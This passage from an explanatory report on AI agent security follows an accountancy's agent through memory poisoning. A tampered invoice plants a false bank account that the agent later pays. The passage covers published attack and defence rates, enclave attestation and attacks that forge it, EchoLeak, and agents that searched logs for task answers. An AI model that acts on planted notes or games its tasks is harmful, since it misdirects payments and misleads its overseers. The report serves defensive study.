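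Cloning a virtual machine or restoring it to an earlier state can duplicate its random-number state and IDs. The standard remedy is an identifier that changes whenever either happens, as UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies. Software that notices the change can reset its random-number generator and replace its IDs. Linux resets its kernel's generator this way, but other generators and existing IDs stay identical, according to Linux Plumbers Conference's *#snapsafe* (2022), a talk summary. Linux has been able to notify programs of the change since version 6.8, according to FOSDEM's *#snapsafety* (2024), a set of conference slides. Programs still have to listen for the notice and act on it.

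AWS advises developers to create IDs and secrets after a machine has started, not while building the image. This is reasonable for a developer who controls the whole program, but an agent installs software as it works, whose developers may never have considered cloning.

A simpler danger is that a snapshot can preserve leftover files. DeepSeek lets agents build training environments and save them as snapshots, and it removes leftover data first so that the snapshot doesn't contain the answers to the task. Huang and colleagues report that agents on the platform searched files and logs for such answers. If the accountancy cloned its agent, any client's payslip left in a temporary folder would be copied too.

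### One restore at the accountancy

Suppose the accountancy keeps its agent's files and notes in the sandbox and saves a full snapshot every night. On Tuesday the email with the false bank details arrives, and the agent writes them into its notes. On Wednesday it installs the faulty scanner and enters the wrong tax treatment for the vans in the online ledger. On Thursday it pays an invoice into the false account. It also learns that the florist has changed its year-end, which is true and useful. On Friday an accountant notices the payment and decides to restore Monday night's snapshot.

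She should pause the agent and save a copy of its current state before restoring Monday's snapshot. The copy is evidence of what happened, and it contains the note about the florist, which the snapshot lacks. Restoring the snapshot removes the false details, the scanner, and the florist's new year-end from the sandbox. The ledger entry for the vans is still wrong, so she corrects it by hand. She also calls the bank about the payment, which it may be unable to recover.

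If she restarts the agent now, the attack may happen again. The email is still in the firm's mailbox, and Monday's snapshot contains no record that the agent has read it. The agent could treat it as new mail and write the same false details into its notes. It could also repeat legitimate work, such as sending a client a reminder that went out on Wednesday. DeepSeek's command log prevented such repetition by reusing recorded results. The accountant has to prevent it herself by removing the email and giving the agent a list of what it did between Tuesday and Friday.

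The scanner may have read any passwords in the sandbox, so the firm should change them. The restored agent will need the new passwords because the snapshot contains the old ones. The snapshot also restores Monday's software, without any security updates installed since. A hosting company could exploit this by deliberately restoring an old snapshot, and encryption alone wouldn't prevent it.

Finally, she copies the note about the florist from the saved state into the restored one. She has to read each of the week's notes before deciding whether to keep it, because the false bank details are in the same file.

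## How can a harmful memory outlast the session it came from?

In memory poisoning, someone causes an agent to store false or harmful content, which then steers later sessions. An ordinary prompt injection works only while the injected text is in the context, but the harness can load a poisoned note again in any later session without further action by the attacker. Deleting the sandbox doesn't help if the notes are outside it, or if the harness copies them into the next one. When an accountant's agent stored a false bank account number, she restored Monday's snapshot and had to read every note from that week, because the false number was in the same file as the true ones.

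For such an attack to work, the agent has to write the false content into memory, a request in a later session has to cause the harness to retrieve it, and the model has to act on it.

### One invoice and nine payments

In March the bakery forwards an invoice from its flour supplier. Someone has tampered with the invoice and added a notice that the supplier has moved to another bank. The agent files the invoice and writes the new account number into its notes. That night the firm deletes the sandbox but keeps the notes.

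The next morning the agent works on the florist's payroll. Its memory search returns notes about the florist, so the false note stays out of the context and does no harm. The same thing happens for three weeks. In April the bakery asks the firm to pay the flour supplier. This time the search returns the false note, and the agent prepares a payment to the attacker's account. At the end of the session it records the payment and the account number, so it now has two notes that agree, and the newer one doesn't mention the invoice.

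The following probabilities are invented, to show how the stages combine. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of writing the false note (w = 0.6). When a payment to the supplier comes up, the search has an 80% chance of returning the note (r = 0.8), and the agent then has a 50% chance of using it (u = 0.5). The chance that the April payment goes to the attacker is:

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24

But the bakery pays this supplier every month, which makes nine payments by December. The agent has to write the note only once, and each payment is another opportunity for retrieval and use. If the payments are independent of each other, the chance that at least one of n payments goes to the attacker is:

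w × (1 − (1 − r × u)ⁿ)

| Illustrative case | 1 payment | 3 payments | 9 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 24% | 47% | 59% |
| Writing half as likely (w = 0.3) | 12% | 24% | 30% |
| Retrieval half as likely (r = 0.4) | 12% | 29% | 52% |

For a single payment, a defence is equally effective whichever stage it weakens. Over nine payments, halving the chance that the agent writes a false note still halves the risk, but halving the chance that it retrieves the note only reduces the risk from 59% to 52%. This is an argument for stopping false notes before the agent stores them.

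The formula is too simple because neither the payments nor the stages are independent. An agent that ignores the note in April will probably ignore it in May, and a filter that recognises the note once may recognise it every time. The stages also affect each other. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, measured this effect by testing four published attacks on four memory systems. When an attacker reworded the malicious text so that later searches would find it, the share that the systems stored fell from 59.4% to 47.3%. The systems also rewrote the text as they stored it, which cut the retrieval rate from 93.1% to 77.9%. Multiplying a writing rate from one experiment by a retrieval rate from another can therefore give the wrong answer.

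### From database access to a single email

Early attacks needed more access than the person who altered the bakery's invoice would have. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentPoison, published in 2024, required the attacker to write directly to the agent's memory database. MINJA, from 2025, required only conversation with the agent, but the attacker had to prepare separate text for each question they wanted to corrupt. It also worked only if the victim's agent later read the memory that the attacker's conversation had created, as can happen when several people share one assistant.

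Wang and colleagues argue that neither attack accounted for how memory systems select and rewrite what they store. Their attack exploits the rewriting. A model that condenses a conversation tends to copy names word for word, so they made the attack's trigger phrase resemble a name. The attack succeeded in up to 95% of tests. For the same reason, a summary of the bakery's invoice would probably keep the supplier's name and account number, which are all the attacker needs.

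### How often agents store false notes

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, studied "sleeper" memory poisoning, in which a document makes an assistant store a false memory about its user that has no effect until a later conversation. They paired documents from 15 kinds of source, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories to create 700 tests. One language model wrote an attack and another criticised its failures until the attack worked across many documents.

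GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 99.8% of tests when it concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and in 91.5% when it was meant to change an agent's later actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rates were 64.2% and 6.5%. These rates depend on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.5's rates fell to 75.0% and 46.5% when a separate program decided what to remember, and they also fell when it ran in a setup imitating Claude's or Gemini's. The 99.8% rate is for one model in one setup, attacked with text refined by trial and error. A simpler attack, a fake user review added to the document, worked on GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time.

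*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Its benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases in six classes. The average "attack success rate" of 50.46% counts false notes that the agent stored, whether or not they influenced a later session. On average, 41.05% of the stored notes did. The table gives both rates for each class, in per cent.

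| Attack class | How the false content gets into memory | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later used | Hermes: stored | Hermes: later used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Text tells the agent to remember something | 18.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 86.3 |
| Conditional command | Text tells it to do so once the user gives an ordinary "yes" | 67.9 | 13.8 | 76.0 | 92.8 |
| Compaction poisoning | A claim recurs so often that the summary includes it | 45.1 | 11.3 | 85.2 | 69.9 |
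| Plausible fact | A false statement fits the agent's rules on what to keep | 8.3 | 5.9 | 64.5 | 42.1 |
| False precedent | An invented record describes a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 |
| Skill insertion | A harmful step enters a procedure that the agent saves for reuse | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3 | 61.7 |

Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' designs. Hermes saves more readily and loads its whole memory into context at the start of each session, while OpenClaw's agent, they say, sees a note only if it searches for it. But according to OpenClaw's documentation, MEMORY.md loads at the start of private sessions, so a false note that reached that file would probably be more dangerous than these figures indicate.

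The bakery's invoice contains a plausible fact, the class that OpenClaw resisted best. But in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent false information by email and calendar invitation to agents with five other memory systems, and the agents stored it about 98% of the time. Most of these systems keep something from every message they process, true or false, so a low storage rate may mean only that an agent remembers little.

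### When the note comes back

Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories, then started new conversations to test whether the memories would be retrieved and used. The memory program retrieved a false memory 90–98% of the time when the user's request was related to it, and 3–18% of the time when the request was unrelated.

In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, once a program had retrieved a false memory for a related request, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model. That range excludes attacks that failed because the false memory was never stored or retrieved. When the researchers ran all three stages together, 3–66% of attacks on related requests led to the intended action. The low end reflects models that rarely stored the false memory. For attacks on preferences and beliefs, the range was 41–74%.

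How an agent treats its memories also affects how often it acts on false ones. ExpeL presents memories as examples of how earlier tasks went instead of as facts. Of the five systems that Torres and colleagues tested, it had the lowest rates, acting on the false content in 28–63% of cases across the four models.

### Many sessions later

In most of these tests, the agent stores the harmful memory in one session and uses it in another. MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, follows an agent through up to 60 tasks after a single piece of poisoned content enters the first. The agent keeps updating its memory throughout each of the benchmark's 155 task sequences. A simple attack succeeded in 8–21% of later tasks, depending on the memory system. Attacks tuned to each system succeeded in 9–46%.

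Results from Graphiti, the graph-based system, show why the stages need to be measured separately. Graphiti stored the poison in nearly every run but retrieved it for only about a third of later tasks. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, it had stored the full text, but the search returned only short facts that did not include the instruction.

The effect faded over later sessions in most of the systems, but in Letta the rate was still about 15% after more than 30 sessions. Letta keeps a core section of memory permanently in the context, and OpenClaw's MEMORY.md is similar in this respect.

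A memory that already holds harmless notes offers some protection. Yang and colleagues gave each system about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, so that the poisoned note had to compete with other notes in every search. The share of affected tasks fell to between 0% and 5%. But with Memora, where 5% of tasks were affected, 45% of the sequences still contained at least one affected task. As with the nine payments, a small chance per task adds up over many tasks. For the accountancy, a false note is probably most dangerous in the first months, when the agent has few others.

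### Hiding the change from the owner

Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, did not mention it to the user and acted on it later, because a user who sees the agent announce a new bank account can object. They trained a model to write the attack emails using a local imitation of a personal agent, then sent one email per case to the real agents.

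On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, 87.5% of the attacks succeeded when the agent checked the inbox in the background, and 75.0% succeeded when the user asked it to check. Five cruder attacks, written by hand, never succeeded on the same model. A firm that tested its agent by emailing it an obvious command to remember something could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent was safe.

Zhang and colleagues then had the user ask the agent to say what it had checked and done. The success rate fell to 1.8%, because the agent usually revealed something. The agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, and the memory affected later behaviour in 48.2%. The request helps only if somebody reads the answer and removes the note, and nobody is there to do that during an overnight background run.

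### Harmful notes with no attacker

An agent can also write a harmful note by mistake. The accountancy's agent recorded the wrong tax treatment for a client's vans, and that note passes through the same three stages as a planted one. Hermes can make this worse. Dash and colleagues describe how, after a task, it may save the steps as a reusable "skill" and treat every step that ran without an error message as confirmed. They discuss this as a route for attackers, but it would work the same way for an honest mistake. Software accepts a wrong tax category without an error message, so each return the agent drafted would seem to confirm the procedure.

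Another route is compaction, in which the model summarizes its context when it fills up. The instructions for writing the summary typically don't ask the model to separate what the owner said from what a document said, so an accountant's instruction and a line from a stranger's invoice can appear side by side in the same style. An attacker can exploit this with a document long enough to fill the context, which triggers compaction while the malicious text is still there. Even without an attacker, a guess the agent made earlier can end up in the summary as an established fact.

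Notes can also persist outside an agent's own memory. Green recounts that OpenAI's agents left each other instructions in a shared package store. No outsider wrote the instructions, and deleting the sandbox of the agent that wrote them would not have removed them.

### Filters and instructions

Filters designed to stop prompt injection miss many attacks on memory. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on MPBench. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. DataFilter caught 23% and flagged 53% of the harmless inputs, which would make it unusable in an office. PromptArmor caught 84% of the attacks that contained a recognisable command or pattern, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary information. Torres and colleagues found a wider gap with a similar filter, which caught 85% of their forceful messages and 6% of their polite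 ones. This weakness is hard to fix because the text of an invoice doesn't show whether the supplier has really changed banks.

Telling the model to be careful works surprisingly well on some models. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic method to improve the warning in the system prompt, and GPT-5.5's storage rate for false preferences and beliefs fell from 99.8% to 1.2%. When the attacker could adapt to the new prompt, the rate rose to 15.2% on GPT-5.5 and reached 64.6% on Kimi-K2.6. Usefulness, measured by whether the models still saved what users directly asked them to save, fell little. But that measure doesn't suit the accountancy, because its agent learns most of what it knows from clients' documents. Under a stricter prompt that forbids forming memories from outside material, the agent would never learn that the florist had changed its year-end.

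### Recording sources and approving notes

A record of provenance, meaning where each memory came from, would let the harness treat the accountants' instructions differently from a line in an invoice. Dash and colleagues recommend it, and Torres and colleagues use it in their defence, AM-Sentry, though they don't measure what it contributes separately. AM-Sentry's middle setting shows how a source label can fail. A language model scores each proposed note from 0 to 1 on its origin, trustworthiness, type and usefulness. The program then computes:

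usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

AM-Sentry admits the note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability, the type score multiplied by the origin score, is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, contact information 0.1 and a plain fact 0. Suppose the judge treats the supplier's new account as contact information from a client's email, which has an origin score of 0.5. The vulnerability is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and AM-Sentry stores the note. If the judge calls it a fact, the vulnerability is zero whatever its origin. The formula gives high scores to instructions from outsiders, but this attacker only supplies information. In tests with Gemini, the middle setting still admitted 70–84% of the false notes.

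The strictest setting is much better at keeping out false notes. The judge answers seven questions, including whether the note could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second model then checks for signs that the note has manipulated the judge. On three of the four models, this setting admitted an average of 15% of the false notes. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that struggled with the format, it admitted 77%.

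The approver in these tests is a language model. The accountants could approve notes themselves, but if they had to approve every note, they would soon click "yes" out of habit. A rule that only a person can confirm a change of bank details would take them little time.

### Checking notes as they come back

AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them. It drops any memory that is irrelevant to the request, contradicts trusted information, contains instructions without a trusted source, or contains a claim from an untrusted source that the agent can't verify. Combined with the strictest rule for writing memories, this screening reduced the attack success rate to below 12% on three models and to 20% on Llama.

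With the memory system A-Mem, the defence reduced how closely answers matched the reference answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 on most models, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test simulated just a week of office work, which is too short to show what an agent loses when it rejects some true notes every day for a year. The attackers in these tests also didn't know about the defence. An attack by Zang and colleagues, which tunes its text to all three stages at once, still succeeded 41–66% of the time against eight other defences.

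Drift detection measures a retrieved note's effect on the agent's behaviour rather than how suspicious the note looks. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, give the example of an agent that retrieves five memories while booking a flight. One looks odd but is harmless, while another looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address. To find the harmful memory, they return to the point before the agent acts, remove the suspect content from one memory and rerun the rest of the task. They record whether the agent's action changes, whether the attack or a rule violation disappears, and whether the task now succeeds.

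Five memories would require five extra runs before each action, which is too slow for live use. Pan and colleagues therefore do the reruns in advance and train a model to predict their results. When the predicted risk of a note exceeds a threshold, DriftGuard rewrites the note before the agent reads it. They report that DriftGuard identifies harmful memories accurately and is fast enough for live use. Rewriting should preserve more useful memory than deletion, because it aims to keep the harmless facts in a note. That advantage would be small in the flour supplier example, where the note contains only the false fact.

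### Going back to an earlier memory

If every defence fails, the firm can restore its memory from before March, but it would lose everything true that the agent has learned since. Deleting only the false note would keep the rest, but this is harder because the agent may have copied the note into later entries, as it did in the accountancy's record of the April payment. In Yang and colleagues' tests with tuned attacks, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved at least one copy that the agent had written after the attack.

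Provenance would be most useful here if the harness recorded which notes the agent had in its context when it wrote each new one. The firm could then find and review everything derived from the invoice instead of discarding nine months of work. It would also have to search the stored transcripts, because the agent can consult them.

Even then, the online ledger would list the attacker's account number next to the April payment. In May, an agent with a clean memory could read that number, mistake it for the supplier's usual account and save it to memory again.

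## What does private computation guarantee?

A sandbox protects the host from the agent, but it doesn't protect the agent's data from the host. The host's administrators can copy even a microVM's memory while it runs. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, protects that data from the host. It is a part of a machine that the processor shields from the machine's other software, including the hypervisor, which creates and manages virtual machines.

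An enclave doesn't restrict the program inside it, so an agent in an enclave still needs a sandbox. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, call the enclave's protection "reverse sandboxing" and combine it with ordinary sandboxing in a system named Omega. Omega runs many agents inside one protected virtual machine. The processor keeps the host out of that machine, and Omega isolates the agents from each other and from the software that controls them. An agent has no network connection of its own. To use a tool, it must send a request to the controlling software, which checks it against rules the user has supplied.

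### One request to an enclave

Suppose the accountancy wants its agent to draft the bakery's return on a server whose owner it doesn't trust. Slightly simplified, Omega would handle the request like this:

1. When the protected virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the first software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the software changes. The first software then hashes each later component and stops the start-up if a hash is wrong.
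2. The accountancy's computer sends the enclave a new random number.
3. Software in the enclave creates a public key and a matching private key, then asks the processor for an attestation report, which is signed evidence of what the enclave is running. The report contains the hash from the first step, the random number, a hash of the public key and a hash of a similar report from the graphics processor (GPU).
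4. The accountancy's computer checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the hashes are the ones it expects.
5. The two sides use their keys to agree on a shared secret key. The host carries their messages but can't work out the key from them.
6. The accountancy encrypts the bakery's papers with the shared key and sends them. The enclave decrypts them in protected memory, where the model drafts the return.
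7. The enclave encrypts the draft and sends it back with a second report, which covers the model, the agent's code, the rules, the input and the result.

The random number stops the host from passing off an old report as a new one. The hash of the public key stops the host from replacing the enclave's public key with its own when it forwards a genuine report. After such a swap, the accountancy would encrypt its clients' papers with the host's key, and the host could read them.

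Attestation can also control the release of existing keys. The agent checks the mail at night, when no accountant is there to approve anything, so the firm could keep the key to its client files on its own small server. The server would release the key only to an enclave with a satisfactory report. Every software update changes the hash, so someone the firm trusts has to approve each update before the agent can open the files again.

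Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to verify their protocol. They showed that if the user's checks succeed, a genuine Omega system computed the result, even when an attacker controls the network. The proof assumes that the attestation hardware works correctly.

### Protected processors and GPUs

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected part of a single program and suited small secrets like keys. Newer designs protect a whole virtual machine, which can run an existing agent with few changes. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys this hardware and compares the main designs.

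| Hardware | What it protects | Main limit for agents |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Each machine has its own memory key, so two machines can't share protected memory |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | It does little to separate the programs inside the machine |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | The technology is new, and most agent uses are research prototypes |
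| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | Data in the GPU's memory | It depends on a protected processor such as one of the first two |

Large models run on GPUs, and a protected virtual machine alone leaves the model and the text it is processing exposed once they move there. The LeftoverLocals vulnerability allowed one customer to reconstruct another's conversation from data left in shared GPU memory. In confidential mode, the processor and GPU encrypt what they send each other, and the GPU keeps the data in a protected region. Forough and colleagues cite measurements in which confidential mode reduced throughput by 4–8%, and by less when the GPU handled many requests at once.

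In tests by Bodea and colleagues, a protected virtual machine took about 18 seconds to start, and an AMD server can hold only about 500 of them. Omega therefore puts many agents in one machine. On a set of web tasks, Omega was 5–20% faster per step than a design that gives each agent its own protected machine. It was 7% slower on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers.

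These figures come from an incomplete prototype that lacked the verified start-up in the first step above and the processor's privilege levels, which are meant to keep a hijacked agent away from the controls. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, which is plausible because an agent calls the controlling software only a few times per step. Nobody has yet tested whether the finished system would withstand an attack.

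### Apple's and Google's private clouds

Apple sends requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to a service called Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* restates the five requirements that the service has to meet:

- Stateless computation: a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the system's design enforces the promises, so they don't depend on staff following a policy.
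- No privileged runtime access: Apple's own engineers can't get at users' data on a running server, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't pick out one person's requests without attacking the system as a whole.
- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can check that the servers run the software Apple has published.

The first requirement rules out persistent memory on the server. An agent like the accountancy's could use such a service for computation, but it would have to store its notes elsewhere and send the relevant ones with every request.

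Apple originally ran the service only on its own chips in its own data centres. In 2026 it extended the service to Google Cloud, using Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. Apple applies the same publication and access rules to the host's software and firmware as to the software in the enclave, so that it does not rely on the hardware alone to keep out someone with privileged access to the host. A separate protected virtual machine holds the keys, away from any outside input. The software that answers requests restarts often, which limits how long an intruder could stay in it.

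Apple also keeps a permanent public-style ledger of the Google machines in the service, meant to make swapped or tampered machines detectable. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two vendors, so one chip maker's mistake or one vendor's stolen key should not be enough to fake a report. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections during its summer preview, so this description partly covers what Apple planned.

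In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, a similar service for its own Gemini models. The service uses attestation and encryption to connect a user's device to a protected environment in the cloud. Google builds the models, designs the chips they run on and operates the data centres. A user worried about Google therefore depends more on outside audits than a user whose phone accepts only Apple-approved software on Google's machines.

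### Protecting a model from the device it runs on

The secret may belong to someone other than the user. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) considers an agent that runs on a phone or similar device, where the company that made the model and the agent's developer don't trust each other. The company wants to stop the device's operating system from copying the model, and the developer wants to keep the agent's instructions hidden.

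AgenTEE puts the agent, the model and any outside applications in separate Arm CCA realms. Each realm starts with public software and sends its owner an attestation report. The owner sends the secret part, such as the model's weights, only after checking the report. The realms then exchange messages through memory that only they can read. But the user types into an ordinary app, so AgenTEE doesn't hide the user's words from a compromised phone.

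The extra protection increased running time by less than 5.15%, compared with ordinary programs on the same device. With the small model GPT-2 Medium, a typical chatbot answer took 98.25 seconds instead of 93.45. With Llama 3.2 1B, it took 289.55 seconds instead of 277.80. Abdollahi and colleagues had to use a cheap prototype board because no commercial hardware with Arm CCA was available, and they expect a modern phone to be much faster. They timed only the exchange between agent and model, so the slowdown could be different for an agent that spends its time calling other applications.

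AgenTEE also excludes physical attacks from its threat model. That is a serious gap if the aim is to keep a model secret from a device's owner, who can take the device apart.

### Attacks on the memory chips

Cloud customers have a similar problem, because the host they are trying to keep out has physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built a device that sits between a server's memory and processor and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and installed it using tweezers and a soldering iron.

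The recorded traffic is encrypted, but Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues used this to steal a key. When the processor signs something, it repeatedly looks up entries in a table, and the secret key determines which ones. The researchers recorded the encrypted table as the processor filled it, then matched each later lookup to an entry, and the sequence of lookups revealed the key.

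Chuang and colleagues stole a key that Intel's attestation depends on from a machine with every security update installed. With it, they could sign a report stating that any program was running in a genuine enclave. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own and ran GPU work without protection. If the accountancy's host did this, the firm's checks would succeed even though the host could read everything. Omega's proof wouldn't help, because the attack breaks the assumption the proof relies on.

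AMD's latest server processors hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but they were still vulnerable to a related attack because that feature doesn't stop someone from reading data off the wires. TEE.fail works on DDR5, the current type of memory. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only on the older DDR4, according to SecurityWeek.

Chip makers expect customers to trust whoever has physical access. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD announced no fix because SEV-SNP is not designed to resist physical attacks. AMD responded the same way to a different attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no software update could change the memory encryption of existing processors. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes for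 an attack on its security processor that also required physical access.

The risk of this attack depends on who hosts the machine. In some cryptocurrency networks, anyone with a valid attestation report can join, so an anonymous operator could carry out the attack at home, whereas an employee of a large cloud provider would have to do it unnoticed in a guarded data centre. Chuang and colleagues recommend that users verify where a machine is, or accept only specific processors known to be in secure places. Apple's ledger of machines serves much the same purpose. The accountancy has no such ledger, and if it rents from a small hosting company, it has little way of knowing who can open the server.

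### Attacks through the host's software

Chip makers claim to stop a malicious host that uses only software, but several attacks in 2026 defeated this protection. In April, Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* described one called Fabricked. AMD relied on the motherboard's firmware to lock certain memory-routing settings at start-up, although that firmware is untrusted under AMD's own security model. Malicious firmware could skip this step, allowing the host to read a protected machine's memory and forge attestation reports.

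In January, CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) announced a flaw of the same name that affects AMD processors from the first Zen generation to the fifth. The host can use it to interfere with how the processor handles the stack, where a program keeps track of what it is doing, and so tamper with the execution of a program in the protected machine. The attack doesn't read the machine's memory. AMD rated the flaw as low severity and told SecurityWeek that patches for server processors had been available since July 2025.

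Two more attacks on AMD, Mior and Skyfall, also require control of the hypervisor, and Mior needs control of the server's start-up firmware too. AMD dated its first fixes 12 August but scheduled the firmware that server makers need for November and December, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). DDRop itself came in September. Until such firmware arrives, the customer depends on the host not to use the flaw. Afterwards, the customer can refuse any machine whose attestation report shows old firmware, which is a good reason to check the version as well as the signature.

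Side channels leak information without breaking the encryption. The hypervisor still manages the protected machine's memory, so it can observe which parts the machine uses and when. The tool TDXRay traces these accesses on Intel hardware down to blocks of a few dozen bytes. AMD's document *TDXRay* calls the techniques known and out of scope, and advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, which take the same steps whatever the secret data. Constant-time code is feasible for a short encryption routine but much harder for a whole agent with a search index and dozens of installed programs. AMD's *SNPeek* takes the same position on a tool for AMD processors, but adds that the newest processors have features against some of the leaks.

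### When data leaves the enclave

Even perfect hardware would protect data only inside the enclave. If the accountancy puts its harness in an enclave but uses an ordinary commercial model over the internet, every context still goes to the model's provider in readable form. To avoid this, the firm has to run a model inside the enclave or use a provider whose servers offer attestation.

The company that runs a tool can also read what the agent sends through it, such as a figure entered in the online ledger or an email to a client. Encryption in transit hides the contents from the host, but not the fact that something was sent. Forough and colleagues point out that the host can still see which tools an agent calls, how often it retrieves information and how many rounds a task takes. At an accountancy, for example, the host could easily interpret a burst of calls to the tax authority's website.

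The host can also switch the machine off, slow it down or refuse to restart it. Enclaves protect secrecy and correct execution, but they don't guarantee availability. If the host has shut down the server on the day a return is due, the accountants can't use their agent, even though it is encrypted.

### The right code and the wrong decision

Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but not what a language model will do with a particular text. An enclave would not have stopped the April payment that the flour supplier's altered invoice caused. The hashes would have been correct throughout, because the attacker changed only a document. Omega's second report could later have confirmed that the invoice was among the inputs, which would have helped an investigation, but the money might have been gone by then.

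As Forough and colleagues explain, a conventional program checks permissions at fixed points, while an agent's permissions are partly sentences in its context, which injected text can imitate. In the 2025 EchoLeak exploit, a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot send out sensitive data without the user doing anything. Running Copilot in an enclave would have kept the cloud operator from reading that data, but it would not have stopped Copilot from sending it to the attacker.

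Attestation also can't detect tampering that happened before the enclave measured the model. Model attestation, which Bodea and colleagues list as Omega's defence against hidden backdoors, ensures that the host hasn't swapped the intended model for another. But an intended model that was backdoored during training will still pass every check, as Forough and colleagues warn.

Omega's rules for tool calls address prompt injection more directly. They can limit which servers an agent contacts, which files it opens and how many times it calls a function, and they can require the user's consent. The model can't alter them, because the controlling software enforces them outside the agent. Bodea and colleagues tested five types of attack on agents using the model GPT-OSS-120B, and found that the attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time without the rules and never succeeded with them.

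That result doesn't generalize far, because the researchers knew the attacks and wrote a rule for each, and the tools were imitations. For one type of attack, in which the injected text changed the amount of a bank transfer, the figure of zero holds only if the user notices and refuses. The rules also only partly restored the agent's accuracy. It made the correct tool call for 99% of requests without an attack, 71.2% under attack without the rules and 81% under attack with them. For the accountancy, a rule that allowed payments only to account numbers on a list the agent couldn't edit would have stopped the April payment. That rule would work just as well without an enclave, but an enclave would stop the host from changing the list.

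### Doing without an enclave

The accountancy could avoid the hosting company by running everything on a machine in its own office. It would no longer need attestation to protect itself from a host, but it would have to buy hardware that can run a good enough model, keep it updated and protect it from theft. Tool calls would still send data out, and a malicious invoice would still reach the model. Apple combines the two approaches, running smaller models on the device and using the cloud for complex reasoning and for agents that use tools.

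Encrypted computation removes the need to trust the host's hardware. With fully homomorphic encryption, the accountancy would encrypt its data and keep the key, and the server would compute on the data without decrypting it. With secure multi-party computation, several servers would each hold a share of the data that reveals nothing on its own, and the data would stay private unless too many of them colluded. Forough and colleagues put the slowdown at a factor of 100 to 10,000. An answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours, and an agent may need dozens of answers for one tax return.

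| Approach | Whom the accountancy has to trust | Cost | What it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own machine | Anyone who can get into the machine | Hardware and upkeep | Any model the hardware can hold |
| Enclave with a confidential GPU | The chip makers, the enclave's software and anyone who can open the server | About 4–8% of GPU throughput, plus slower start-up | Large models and tools |
| Encrypted computation | The encryption method and its software; with several servers, also that they don't collude | 100 to 10,000 times slower | Small, specialised calculations |

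Some designs try to get most of the benefit with less overhead. TEESlice keeps only the most sensitive layers of a model in an enclave and runs the rest on an unprotected GPU. Partial protection of this kind can fail badly. Forough and colleagues report a 2026 attack that recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. It targeted partly protected models that reused precomputed secrets to save time. Another design, CMIF, replaces sensitive words with similar ones before they leave the enclave. That may work for a chatbot, but the sensitive words in a tax return are often the figures, and replacing them with similar figures would make the return wrong.

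## Can stored memory be kept private from the company that hosts it?

Apple's private cloud keeps no personal data after it answers a request, but the accountancy's agent has to remember eighty clients' habits from one month to the next. Enclave memory is limited and expensive, so a year of notes has to go on an ordinary disk that the host controls. The firm could encrypt every note before it leaves the enclave, which would hide the contents from the host, but the host could still see which notes the agent reads.

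### What encrypted records give away

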